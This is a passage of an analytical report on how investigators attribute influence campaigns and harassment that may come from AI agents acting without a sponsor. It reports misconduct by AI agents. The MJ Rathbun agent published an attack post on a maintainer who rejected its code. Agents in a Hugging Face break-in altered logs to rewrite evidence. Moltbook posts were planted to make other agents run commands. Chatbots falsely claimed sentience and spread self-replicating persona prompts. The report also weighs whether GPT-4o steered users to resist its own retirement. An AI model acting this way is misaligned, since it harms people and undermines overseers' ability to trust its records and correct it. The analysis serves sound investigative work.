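Analysts are more likely to mistake benefit for responsibility when they already expect a particular culprit. Palmertz lists two related errors: drawing strong conclusions from weak signals, and confirmation bias among analysts primed to expect interference. Nearly half of the attributions in Pamment and Smith's sample were to Russian actors. Pamment and Smith think this probably did not accurately reflect who was active. Analysts knew Russia's methods well, had made Russia a priority and had legal precedents for naming it.

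A better test is whether the beneficiary did something that a lucky bystander could not have done. Smith, Pamment and colleagues describe a false story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other, which at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets published. Some of them cited a propagandist's personal Telegram channel as the source, but TASS, the Russian state news agency, had published the story before it appeared there. A bystander can repeat a claim only after it is public, so the timing is much better evidence of coordination than the fact that the story helped Russia.

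### An explanation left off the list

A small calculation shows how leaving out an explanation distorts the result. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose several hundred accounts argue that a company should keep an old AI model in service. They post at all hours and buy no advertising, and investigators have found no messages from a client. The analyst considers three explanations: a state is behind the accounts, a firm is, or they belong to unconnected citizens.

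Bayes' theorem, which Smith, Ehrett and Warren used to sort accounts, multiplies two numbers for each explanation. The prior is how probable the explanation seemed before this evidence, and the likelihood is the chance of seeing this evidence if the explanation is true. Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all the listed explanations makes the results add up to 100%.

The analyst gives the state a prior of 0.5, the firm 0.3 and the citizens 0.2. The likelihoods are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.02. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.050, 0.030 and 0.004, which add up to 0.084. The probability that the state was responsible is therefore 0.050 ÷ 0.084, or about 60%, and the probability for the firm is about 36%. Their combined probability is about 95%, so the analyst would report that a state or a firm was almost certainly behind the campaign.

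Now the analyst adds a fourth explanation, an AI system without a sponsor, and gives it a prior of 0.05. The other three priors shrink by 5% so that the total is still 1. One would expect such a system to produce this evidence, so the analyst sets the likelihood of the evidence under this explanation at 0.60.

| Explanation | Likelihood | Prior (three explanations) | Result | Prior (four explanations) | Result |
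|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.10 | 0.500 | 59.5% | 0.475 | 43.3% |
| Firm | 0.10 | 0.300 | 35.7% | 0.285 | 26.0% |
| Unconnected citizens | 0.02 | 0.200 | 4.8% | 0.190 | 3.5% |
| AI system without a sponsor | 0.60 | none | none | 0.050 | 27.3% |

The AI system gets a probability of 27%, and the combined probability for the state and the firm falls from 95% to 69%. On one of the scales that Smith, Pamment and colleagues compare, this is a drop from "almost certain" to "probable", although the evidence is the same.

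By leaving out the AI system, the analyst in effect gave it a probability of zero and divided its share among the other explanations. Any method that omits an explanation does this, however carefully the rest are assessed. The state is still five thirds as likely as the firm, so the omission does not affect the choice between them, but it matters a great deal when judging whether anybody ordered the campaign.

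The 27% depends heavily on the invented inputs. With a prior of 0.01, the probability of an AI system would be 7%, and the combined probability of the state and the firm would be 89%. If the evidence fitted an AI system no better than it fitted a state, a prior of 0.05 would rise only to 6%. Analysts have little basis for choosing either the prior or how well the evidence fits an AI system. The calculation therefore justifies including an AI system among the possible explanations, but it doesn't justify believing that one was responsible.

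An analyst who hadn't thought of AI might still suspect that the right explanation was missing from the list, because the evidence had no more than a 10% chance under any of the first three. However, detailed evidence is improbable under any explanation, so the analyst would need to know how well the usual explanations predict the evidence in campaigns whose sponsors are known.

After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face did not know whether the agents' model was hosted or open-weight, but in both cases it described, an attacker had chosen the model for the job. It did not mention the true explanation, which was that the break-in came from OpenAI's own test. More analysis of the same logs might have helped Hugging Face choose between its two possibilities without bringing it closer to the truth.

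The attribution frameworks do not require a calculation like this one. Smith, Pamment and colleagues ask for independent signs from at least two kinds of evidence, and treat agreement between them as grounds for high confidence. This guards against relying on a single misleading clue, but not against overlooking a possible explanation. All three kinds of evidence can fit a state better than they fit ordinary citizens, and still fit something else better than either.

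### Reporting a network as unattributed

Analysts can reply that they do not have to name anyone, and often they don't. Pamment and Smith looked at 520 takedown records from large platforms and found that about a third had no clear attribution. They also question whether the drive to publish an attribution, however vague, is always justified.

In one announcement, Twitter reported acting against two sets of accounts without settling who was responsible for them. The first was 418 accounts that mostly seemed to come from Russia and often behaved like the Internet Research Agency's, but Twitter would not definitively attribute them to the agency. The second was 764 accounts located in Venezuela, which Twitter removed but could not definitively tie to a foreign government's operation.

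Withholding a sponsor's name is much better than guessing, and it protects bystanders from a false accusation. But "unattributed" usually means that analysts do not know which sponsor was responsible, and readers will tend to assume that there was one. In the invented example, an analyst who could not choose between the state at 60% and the firm at 36% might decline to name either, but could still make the mistake of writing that some organisation was almost certainly behind the campaign, because the probability of that across the three explanations is 95%.

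The same assumption affects cases in which analysts name an operator. Public relations, marketing and communications companies were the largest category in the takedown records, with about 21% of attributions, compared with 7% for governments. Pamment and Smith infer that these companies probably worked for an undisclosed client. That is a good guess about a marketing company, since such companies usually run campaigns for clients, but it would be a poor one about someone whose AI agent had started a campaign while doing another job.

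Analysts could fix much of this by listing the explanations they considered. Smith, Pamment and colleagues already recommend that every major claim come with a confidence range, the kinds of evidence behind it and a note on important gaps. A list of rejected explanations would add a sentence or two. But a government caught running a campaign could use any mention of a sponsorless AI system as an alibi, so analysts would have to say how probable they thought that explanation was, and why.

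### When international law holds a state responsible

Governments that want to retaliate against another state need more than an analyst's judgement. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three meanings of attribution. Technical attribution establishes where an operation came from and how it worked. Political attribution is a public accusation. Legal attribution treats conduct as the act of a state under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001.

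A government can make a political accusation without meeting the legal standard. But it can take countermeasures (normally illegal acts that the law permits in response to another state's wrongdoing) only if the conduct is legally attributable to the other state and breaks an international obligation. Much lawful persuasion would fail the second condition, whoever was behind it.

States are responsible for their own organs, such as armies and intelligence agencies. For private groups, the usual rule is Article 8 of the Commission's text, which covers people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of, that State". Mackenzie-Gray Scott applies this rule to influence campaigns in *State Outsourcing of Information Operations*.

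A state gives instructions when it asks a group to do something, and it is not responsible under this rule if the group goes beyond them. Direction probably means leading the group over time without giving express orders. Courts and scholars disagree most about what control means. The majority view, from a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, requires effective control, meaning the state controls the specific operation throughout and could stop it from succeeding. A less demanding test, from a 1999 judgment of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, requires the state to support an organised armed group and help coordinate or plan its activities.

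Chen and colleagues stress that sympathizing with a group, encouraging it, giving it money or tools, or tolerating its activities is not enough to make a state responsible under Article 8. The law is stricter here than much influence analysis, because a state that simply benefits from a campaign is not legally responsible for it.

Article 8 does not make any state responsible for a campaign that a private operator's AI agent starts without a state's instructions, direction or control. It also refers to "a person or group of persons", so lawyers would look for the people behind the software. Chen and colleagues warn that automated systems can obscure the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally required.

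A state could still be legally responsible for a campaign nobody ordered if a state organ, such as an intelligence agency, ran the AI agent, or if the government later adopted the campaign as its own. States are responsible for their organs' official conduct even when those organs exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If an intelligence agency set an agent to summarise foreign news and the agent began a campaign abroad, other governments could argue that the campaign was the agency's conduct. Adoption would have to be clear and explicit, so approving of the campaign would not be enough.

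Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that Article 8 is too narrow even for ordinary influence operations. He describes a state that hires a contractor to spread anti-vaccine messages, then holds a review that finds its officials had too little control over the contractor. The state wanted the campaign and paid for it, but its poor supervision helps it avoid responsibility. He would return to an earlier draft from the 1970s, in which the test was whether the group was in fact acting on the state's behalf.

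The older test would catch more hidden sponsors, but it also applies only when a group acts for a state, just as domestic disclosure laws apply only when there is a client to disclose. If a private operator's agent acted for nobody, both tests would correctly find no responsible state. But Article 8 might also find none if a state had ordered the campaign through a loosely supervised contractor. Investigators therefore cannot treat the lack of a legally responsible state as evidence that nobody ordered the campaign.

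## Showing that no person ordered what an agent did

An operator whose agent has done something embarrassing can say that the agent acted on its own. That may be true, but an operator who ordered the act would have good reason to say the same. Outsiders had to choose between these possibilities in February 2026, after the agent MJ Rathbun attacked a volunteer programmer.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

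MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns an AI model into a personal assistant with its own files, tools and schedule. The agent used an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to propose a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's maintainers, rejected the proposal. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a person to be involved in new code, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from.

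The agent researched Shambaugh, published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him for the rejection, and linked to it in the discussion of its code. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. The agent later published an apology. The Wall Street Journal covered the story but could not identify the agent's creator, according to Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*.

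Shambaugh asked for help analysing the agent's behaviour, and Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract its activity from GitHub. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was running autonomously at the time, but he accepted that somebody could have started the session with instructions to hit back at anyone who got in the way.

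Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its instructions were to find and fix bugs, set its own reminders to check for replies, and blog often about its work. The operator reported sending it only short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator probably left out a "not", since the lines on either side are denials.

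The operator also published the agent's "soul document", a file of plain-English instructions that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and to champion free speech. It contained no order to attack critics and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get past a model's safety training.

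### What rests on the operator's word

Shambaugh put odds on three explanations.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without anyone ordering, reviewing or approving it | 75% | It worked too fast for a person, wrote in a different style from the operator, apologised, and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days, and could send messages to the agent throughout the 59 hours |
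| A person wrote the attack while pretending to be an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people do pose as agents |

Much of the evidence for the 75% shows that software did the work, but not whether anyone ordered it. If the operator had typed "go after him" once, the agent could still have run for 59 hours, researched its target at inhuman speed and written in the same style. That evidence is equally likely with or without an order, so it favours neither. Shambaugh's odds of nearly four to one against an order therefore depend on a few weaker points, such as the apology, the lack of further attacks and the operator's denial.

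No outsider has seen the messages between the operator and the agent. Only the operator's word supports the claims that the messages were short, that none ordered the attack, and that the operator did not read the post beforehand. The agent wrote in a comment that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. But in the same comment it seemed to claim that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight. The soul document has slightly better support because the agent's blog carried a matching copy, missing only the last few lines, though the operator could also post to that blog.

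Even if the denial is true, it is unclear how much the operator contributed. The operator may have written a combative soul document, which would make an attack foreseeable even if nobody intended one. Or the agent may have made itself more combative by editing the document, since OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for agents to update it. The misspelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" suggests that a person wrote that line, but the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared.

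Another agent reacted similarly to rejection. After Wikipedia's editors banned it from contributing, it wrote several blog posts complaining about them, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. This makes it slightly more plausible that agents do this unprompted, but a person could have been behind those posts too.

### Why a post cannot settle the question

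Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that nobody can tell from a post whether a person ordered it. Their example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, which opened in January 2026 and where people take part through the agents they set up. For each post they define a hidden variable *z*, which is 0 if the agent produced the post on its own and 1 if a person directed it. They claim that an observer cannot determine *z* from the post's text, its timing, the community where it appeared, or the votes and replies it received.

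When an agent writes a post unprompted, a person could have gotten the same post by privately telling the agent to write about that topic, in that community's style, at about that time. Both histories fit all the observer's evidence, so the observer cannot rule out either.

The argument assumes that operators can give an agent any instructions, that they do so before the observer starts watching, and that the observer never sees the agent's configuration. Zerhoudi and colleagues call their claim a conjecture and support it with this construction rather than a formal proof. They accept that a platform could partly solve the problem by publishing its agents' instructions.

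They also allow an exception for very fast reactions. Suppose an event happens at time *t* and an agent posts about it at *t* + δ. If δ is shorter than the time a person would need to write and send an instruction, the agent probably acted on its own, but a longer δ doesn't show whether a person ordered the post.

The exception does not cover standing orders, which a person gives in advance. If an agent's soul document told it to attack anyone who rejected its code, it could do so within seconds, and the speed would show only that nobody had ordered that particular attack at that moment. In the Rathbun case, Shambaugh raised a standing order as one possibility before the operator came forward.

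Large groups of agents can reveal more than single posts. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a share measured in a sample is likely to be from the true share:

P(|measured − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here *n* is the number of agents and ε is the size of the error. If 18,750 agents are independent, the chance of an error of two percentage points or more is below one in a million. Independence is doubtful on Moltbook, where one person could run hundreds of agents.

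Zerhoudi and colleagues compared two groups of about that size, formed using signals such as reputation scores, verified email addresses and links to an owner's account. Agents that scored well on these signals were active in twice as many communities as those that scored badly, and their posts received 1.6 times as many upvotes. But the researchers did not know which agents were following orders, so the comparison does not show what share of the posts were directed by people.

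About 27% of the posts in the study contained private information, such as passwords, locations or an operator's identity. Such leaks can suggest that a person was directing the agent, but a person could still have ordered a post that contains none.

### Being unable to prove it and being unable to know it

Zerhoudi and colleagues show that a person could always have ordered what an agent did, but not how probable that is. Investigators can estimate this probability even when the posts look the same with or without an order.

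Suppose maintainers reject code from 1,000 agents. Twenty operators respond by ordering their agents to attack, and the agents do. If 5% of the other 980 agents attack unprompted, that adds 49 attacks, so operators ordered 20 of the 69, or 29%. If only 0.5% attack unprompted, that adds about 5, and the ordered share rises to 80%. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the rate of unprompted attacks by giving copies of an agent the same files, rejecting their code many times and counting how many attack.

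Such a test would need many runs. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw in a controlled setting and found that identical actions under fixed conditions did not leave identical traces. If none of 100 copies attacked anyone, the true rate of attacks would probably be below about 3%. That would make the operator's denial harder to believe but would not disprove it. The copies would also lack some of the original agent's input, because OpenClaw does not save everything it sends to the model.

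Investigators can learn much more if they can see inside the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which sets out a process for investigating AI incidents, gives an invented example in which a model's provider can trace harmful behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator without that access can show that the behaviour is systematic, but not whether it comes from the model or from what someone fed into it.

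METR and Redwood Research could work out the agents' motives in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face because they had access to OpenAI's internal transcripts. Some of the agents tried to rewrite this evidence and altered logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from a different source, and the investigators found no successful changes to it in the period they studied.

### Reading posting times

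Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous agents from human-influenced ones using only public posts. OpenClaw agents have a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes them to check whether there is anything to do. Moltbook's standard instructions set the interval to at least four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, while a person who keeps stepping in would make the timing less regular.

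The test uses the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so its CoV is about 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours also average 4 hours, but their standard deviation is about 5.8, so the CoV is about 1.4. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. An account that posts at random times has a CoV of about 1.

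| Li's classification | Accounts | Share of all 55,932 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous (CoV below 0.5) | 1,510 | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous (0.5 to 1.0) | 2,941 | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced (above 1.0) | 5,387 | 9.6% |
| Not scored (fewer than five posts) | 46,094 | 82.4% |

Of the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. Across the whole platform, the method left about 88% of accounts without a verdict. Shambaugh evidently had this study in mind when he wrote that people masquerading as bots produced an estimated 54% of Moltbook's activity. But the figure is a share of scored accounts, not of activity, and it includes people who were prompting real agents.

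The cut-offs also misplace some agents that nobody is prompting. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts at each check with probability *p*. The gaps between its posts then have a CoV of √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its checks scores 0.71, which is ambiguous. It would have to post at more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous.

Regular timing does not prove autonomy. The accounts that Li called autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. An agent making one post at each four-hour check would post only six times a day, so some of these accounts may have been simple scripts that a person had put on a timer.

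Li's main evidence that the method works comes from a security breach that forced Moltbook offline for 44 hours, by Li's account. When the site reopened, it had cancelled every agent's login credentials, so people had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li treats this as a natural experiment that affected human-run and autonomous agents differently, because people who were actively prompting their agents should have noticed the change and returned first. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

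But Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% in the days after the site reopened, and attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before people did. This contradicts the claim that human-influenced accounts returned first. The exact closing and reopening times in the paper are also about 68 hours apart, not 44. Even if human-influenced accounts did return first, this would show only that their operators were paying attention, not that they dictated the posts.

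The study is more convincing about Moltbook's famous posts, in which agents seemed to found a religion or declare hostility to humanity. Li looked for the first account to post about each of six such themes and found that none was clearly autonomous. Li also reports that Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. Tracing a post to a marketer is much better evidence of human involvement than irregular posting times, because it identifies someone with a reason to write the post.

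### Instructions written in advance

A person can write "praise this product every four hours" into an agent's files and never intervene again. Li's method would class the account as autonomous, even though it was following that person's instruction.

This is a problem for any reading of Moltbook that relies on timing. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs concluded that the agents there have "delegated agency" rather than full autonomy, because people write the files that set their beliefs, personality and posting rules. On that view, Li's categories distinguish between people who prompt an agent day to day and people who gave it instructions earlier.

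10a Labs goes a little too far in treating the agents' files as the work of their human creators. It includes the memory file, but Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw agents often build up their own memories as they run. An agent can also edit its soul document. 10a Labs also notes that agents respond to each other and to what the platform shows them, which can produce outcomes that no single person controls.

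Someone other than the operator can also give the orders. 10a Labs found posts on Moltbook meant to get other people's agents to run commands or install untrusted software. If an agent obeyed one, a person would have ordered what it did, but the operator could truthfully deny knowing about it. Shambaugh's three explanations leave out this possibility. To rule it out, an investigator would have to check what MJ Rathbun had been reading.

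People are often involved in what an agent does without ordering it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw agents and found that most acts that seemed autonomous still involved some human oversight. Someone had noticed a failure, restarted a job or told the agent to check its email. An investigator who found a message telling the agent to check its email could conclude that a person had been involved, but not that the person had ordered an attack.

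Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting each act into one of four classes: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, or indeterminate. If the operator's account is accurate, MJ Rathbun's attack falls somewhere between an interpretation of the instruction "Don't stand down" and an act the agent started itself. Without the operator's messages, "indeterminate" is the safest classification.

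### Blaming the agent

Investigators may need only one message to prove that someone ordered an act. To prove that nobody did, they would have to rule out every message, file, schedule and planted instruction that could have carried an order. A sponsor can therefore order a campaign, delete the messages and blame the agent.

People may readily accept a sponsor's excuse that an agent acted without orders. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78.4 and the user 45. The user in the story had given a harmless instruction, but a sponsor who falsely claimed to have done so could get the same sympathy.

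For decades, some defendants in computer-crime cases have offered a similar excuse, that a hacker or malicious software used their machine. Lawyers call this the "some other dude did it" defence. In one such case, the prosecution hoped to show that an intruder would have left traces and that there were none. The defendant was acquitted in 2003, and an expert witness for the prosecution afterwards told The Register (2003) that "it's difficult to prove something hasn't happened".

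The excuse could still fail after the acquittal. *Technical SODDI Defenses* (2014) reviewed ten years of American cases and found that the defence had largely failed in criminal trials but done better in civil ones, particularly copyright cases. *R v F (2025)* describes a more recent trial in which a forensic specialist and a police investigator tested a defendant's claim of hacking and presented the results to the jury.

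The same approach is harder to use when an operator blames an agent. If a defendant blames a hacker who doesn't exist, the lack of traces counts against the defendant. But an agent that carried out an attack leaves plenty of traces whether or not anyone ordered it, so investigators have to look for the order itself.

In California civil cases, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously (Civil Code section 1714.46). The governor signed the law in October 2025, according to Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Defendants can still present evidence about causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm, so what an operator told an agent remains relevant.

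The law is useful for deciding who may have to pay, because the victim does not need to prove that anyone ordered what the agent did, but it does not help analysts decide whether an influence campaign had a sponsor. A lawsuit also requires a defendant, and the public still does not know who ran MJ Rathbun.

A sponsor can use this excuse without lying about everything. IntelEye's co-founder said its model chose what its accounts posted, which could be true of a campaign that a firm deliberately set up. Someone who wants critics harassed could give an agent a combative personality, send it where people will reject its work, and wait. The operator's messages would contain no order to attack, and the published soul document might look as mild as MJ Rathbun's. Investigators would need evidence of why the operator chose those instructions, such as messages to a client or earlier tests in which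 the agent behaved the same way.

### Records that could settle a case

In *Towards AI Forensics* (2020), Schneider and Breitinger asked how investigators could connect an event to an AI system, its owner or its creator. As AI systems act more independently, their output no longer follows directly from what a user typed. According to *FALC* (2026), which proposes a research agenda for AI forensics, investigators can attribute an AI system's malicious act to a person only if they know what caused the system to act.

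For an OpenClaw agent, most of that evidence is on the computer that runs it. Gruber and Hilgert installed the software on a test machine, gave it tasks and compared the disk before and after each task to find out what the software recorded.

| Record | What it can show | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages from people, the agent's reasoning as far as the provider reveals it, and each tool the agent used | Someone with access to the machine can alter or delete them |
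| Soul document and memory files | Standing instructions and what the agent had stored | They change over time, and a person can edit them without leaving a trace in the transcripts |
| Scheduled-job logs | Acts that did not follow a message from a person | A person may have requested the schedule |
| Runtime logs | Tool use that someone has removed from the transcripts | OpenClaw is set to delete them after 24 hours |

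These records are most useful together. If a runtime log shows an action that the transcript lacks, someone may have tampered with the transcript. When a person deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so investigators may still be able to read it. Messages that arrive through Telegram can carry the sender's name and account number, which could tie an order to an account.

In the MJ Rathbun case, the best place to look for a direct order would be the agent's transcript between the rejection and the attack. The history of the soul document, which Shambaugh requested before the operator came forward, could show whether the document ever contained a standing order. If the agent added "Don't stand down" with its own tools, its transcripts should contain the edit, and if they don't, a person probably typed the line in.

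The agent's reasoning would help too, but investigators could not fully trust it. Many providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, and Gruber and Hilgert cite research showing that models often leave out what influenced their answers. A transcript in which the agent reasoned its way to an attack after reading the rejection would support the operator's denial, but the operator could still have given an instruction that the agent never mentioned.

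The operator has since deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down, so the deletion may not have been an attempt to hide anything. But unless the operator kept copies, it destroyed the best evidence for the operator's denial and any evidence against it. The model providers may still have logs of what they received, though the operator had switched between several providers.

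An operator who expects to need this defence could have someone else keep copies of the transcripts and every version of the agent's files from the day it starts. A complete set with no order in it would make the operator's denial much more believable. But it could not rule out an order that reached the agent indirectly, for instance through a web page the operator wrote for it to find. Investigators who have such a set can report that they found no order in the records they checked, and list the records they could not get.

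## Lawful acts by real people that benefit an AI system

Logs and instruction files can help investigators when an agent has done something itself, such as publishing an attack. They help much less when people act lawfully under their own names and an AI system benefits. The two closest public cases are the users' campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o in service and a 2025 report of people spreading material for characters their chatbots had taken on. Neither is a proven influence operation, and in both it is hard to tell what the AI system contributed, if anything.

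### Goal, habit or coincidence

People may act in ways that benefit an AI system because the system pursues that outcome as a goal, because its trained behavior produces the outcome without such a goal, or by coincidence. The same posts and petitions could appear in all three cases, so investigators would have to test the system to tell them apart.

A system with the goal of staying in service would change its behaviour when circumstances changed. Suppose researchers tell some copies of a chatbot that its developer takes petitions seriously, and tell others that the developer ignores petitions but listens to large business customers. If the first group steers users towards petitions and the second towards complaining through their employers, a goal explains this better than a habit does. The copies might only be imitating familiar stories about AIs that fight to survive, but users would face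 the same pressure either way.

A model's habits stay the same whether or not it faces retirement. Suppose a developer trains a model to give replies that users rate highly, and users like warmth and flattery. Some of them grow attached to the model and later oppose its retirement, although it would have flattered them just as much if nobody had planned to retire it. Researchers can test for this by separately varying the model's warmth and what they tell it about its future. If the model acts the same whatever they tell it, but users stop defending it once its developer trains the warmth out, the habit explains the users' support.

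A chatbot may habitually claim to be conscious. A person who believes the claim has a moral reason to protect the chatbot, even if it has no goal. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The rate is probably far lower in ordinary use, because the researchers sought out conversations that had gone badly.

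If people would have acted the same way without any influence from the AI system, the benefit to the system is a coincidence. People protest changes to products that cannot persuade them, as Reddit's users did when they staged blackouts over changes to the site. Investigators can therefore ask what independent reasons people had to act, such as work that depended on the product, and how customers react when a company withdraws a product that cannot converse.

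An AI system is a cause of what people do only if its goals or habits helped lead them to do it. If "sponsorless influence" also covered acts that benefit the system by coincidence, it would include every satisfied customer who asked a company to keep selling a product. Such coincidences may still matter for other reasons. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps in adopting AI, without an abrupt takeover.

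### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the option to choose a model. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. Chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*.

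The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". About 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February, bringing hundreds of paper cranes, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*. In July a coalition under an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run it. By 11 October the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and OpenAI had not agreed to the campaigners' demands.

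Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. More than half of those accounts posted only once, while the ten busiest wrote 28% of the posts. Enthusiasts post in this pattern, but so might a few operators driving a campaign. Lai kept posts from automated accounts in the data, so the figures don't show how many of the 381 were people.

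The campaign was small enough to have grown without help. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, an estimate for 2025 given in the report on chatbot characters, then 0.1% of them would be about 190,000 people. If one in 30 of those people had posted, that would have been enough to produce all the accounts Wu found.

Posting also rose and fell with OpenAI's announcements, as one would expect from customers reacting to news. The users gave ordinary reasons. Of the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship with the model, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an adequate replacement. Lai quotes someone who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow".

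Wu's percentages are approximate. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one people were campaigning for, sorted the posts into categories. Wu has so far checked only how it categorized the reasons, on a sample of 200.

Some of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change. Lai found demands for users' rights in 52% of posts that used coercive terms such as "forced", compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The coercive group had only 31 posts, so the gap is suggestive at best. It fits a familiar kind of consumer protest, in which people object more strongly to a change when they can't refuse it.

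There is also reasonable evidence that GPT-4o's behavior contributed. OpenAI withdrew an update to the model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and later said that GPT-5 produced less unhealthy emotional reliance than GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

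OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day as several other models, including GPT-4.1 and the original GPT-5, but singled out GPT-4o for a special explanation. If people hated losing any model, there should have been similar campaigns for the others. The models are not closely comparable, though, because GPT-4o had been the default for so long that many more people had time to get used to it.

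There is very little public evidence that GPT-4o pursued its own survival. Lai and Wu studied posts, not the private conversations in which a chatbot might have urged someone to protest. Wu's list of demands is slight evidence against such a goal. A system trying to stay in operation would benefit most from having its weights published, because its developer could then never switch off every copy, but only 3.5% of the posts that made a demand asked for long-term preservation or independent use. This evidence is slight because a cleverer system might have stuck to demands that more people would support.

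Private conversations with GPT-4o would be much better evidence. An investigator would look for cases in which the model raised its retirement unprompted, suggested a protest, and changed its suggestion when the user said protests did not work. Helping someone write a petition on request would not count, since the model helped people write almost anything.

The campaigners have had to argue that they are real people. About 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to hostile portrayals, including claims that supporters were addicted or delusional and that their posts were spam or came from fake accounts. An investigator who described the campaign as an AI system's operation, on the evidence now public, would in effect be repeating the accusation that the accounts are fake.

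### The report on "parasitic" personas

On 11 September 2025, Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks. Lopez had read through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners seemed to be posting on behalf of their chatbots. Typically, the chatbot had taken on a named persona that claimed to be self-aware. These personas tended to use spiral imagery and mystical language.

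Lopez found almost nothing of the kind before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, usually among people using GPT-4o. Over the following months the owners introduced their personas on Reddit, and then many of them began a project together. Some shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on GPT-5. Others stored descriptions of a persona so it could reappear later, founded online communities, or wrote manifestos they hoped would end up in the training data of future models. Some campaigned for AI rights, mostly without deception. By July some accounts were posting almost nothing that a person had written.

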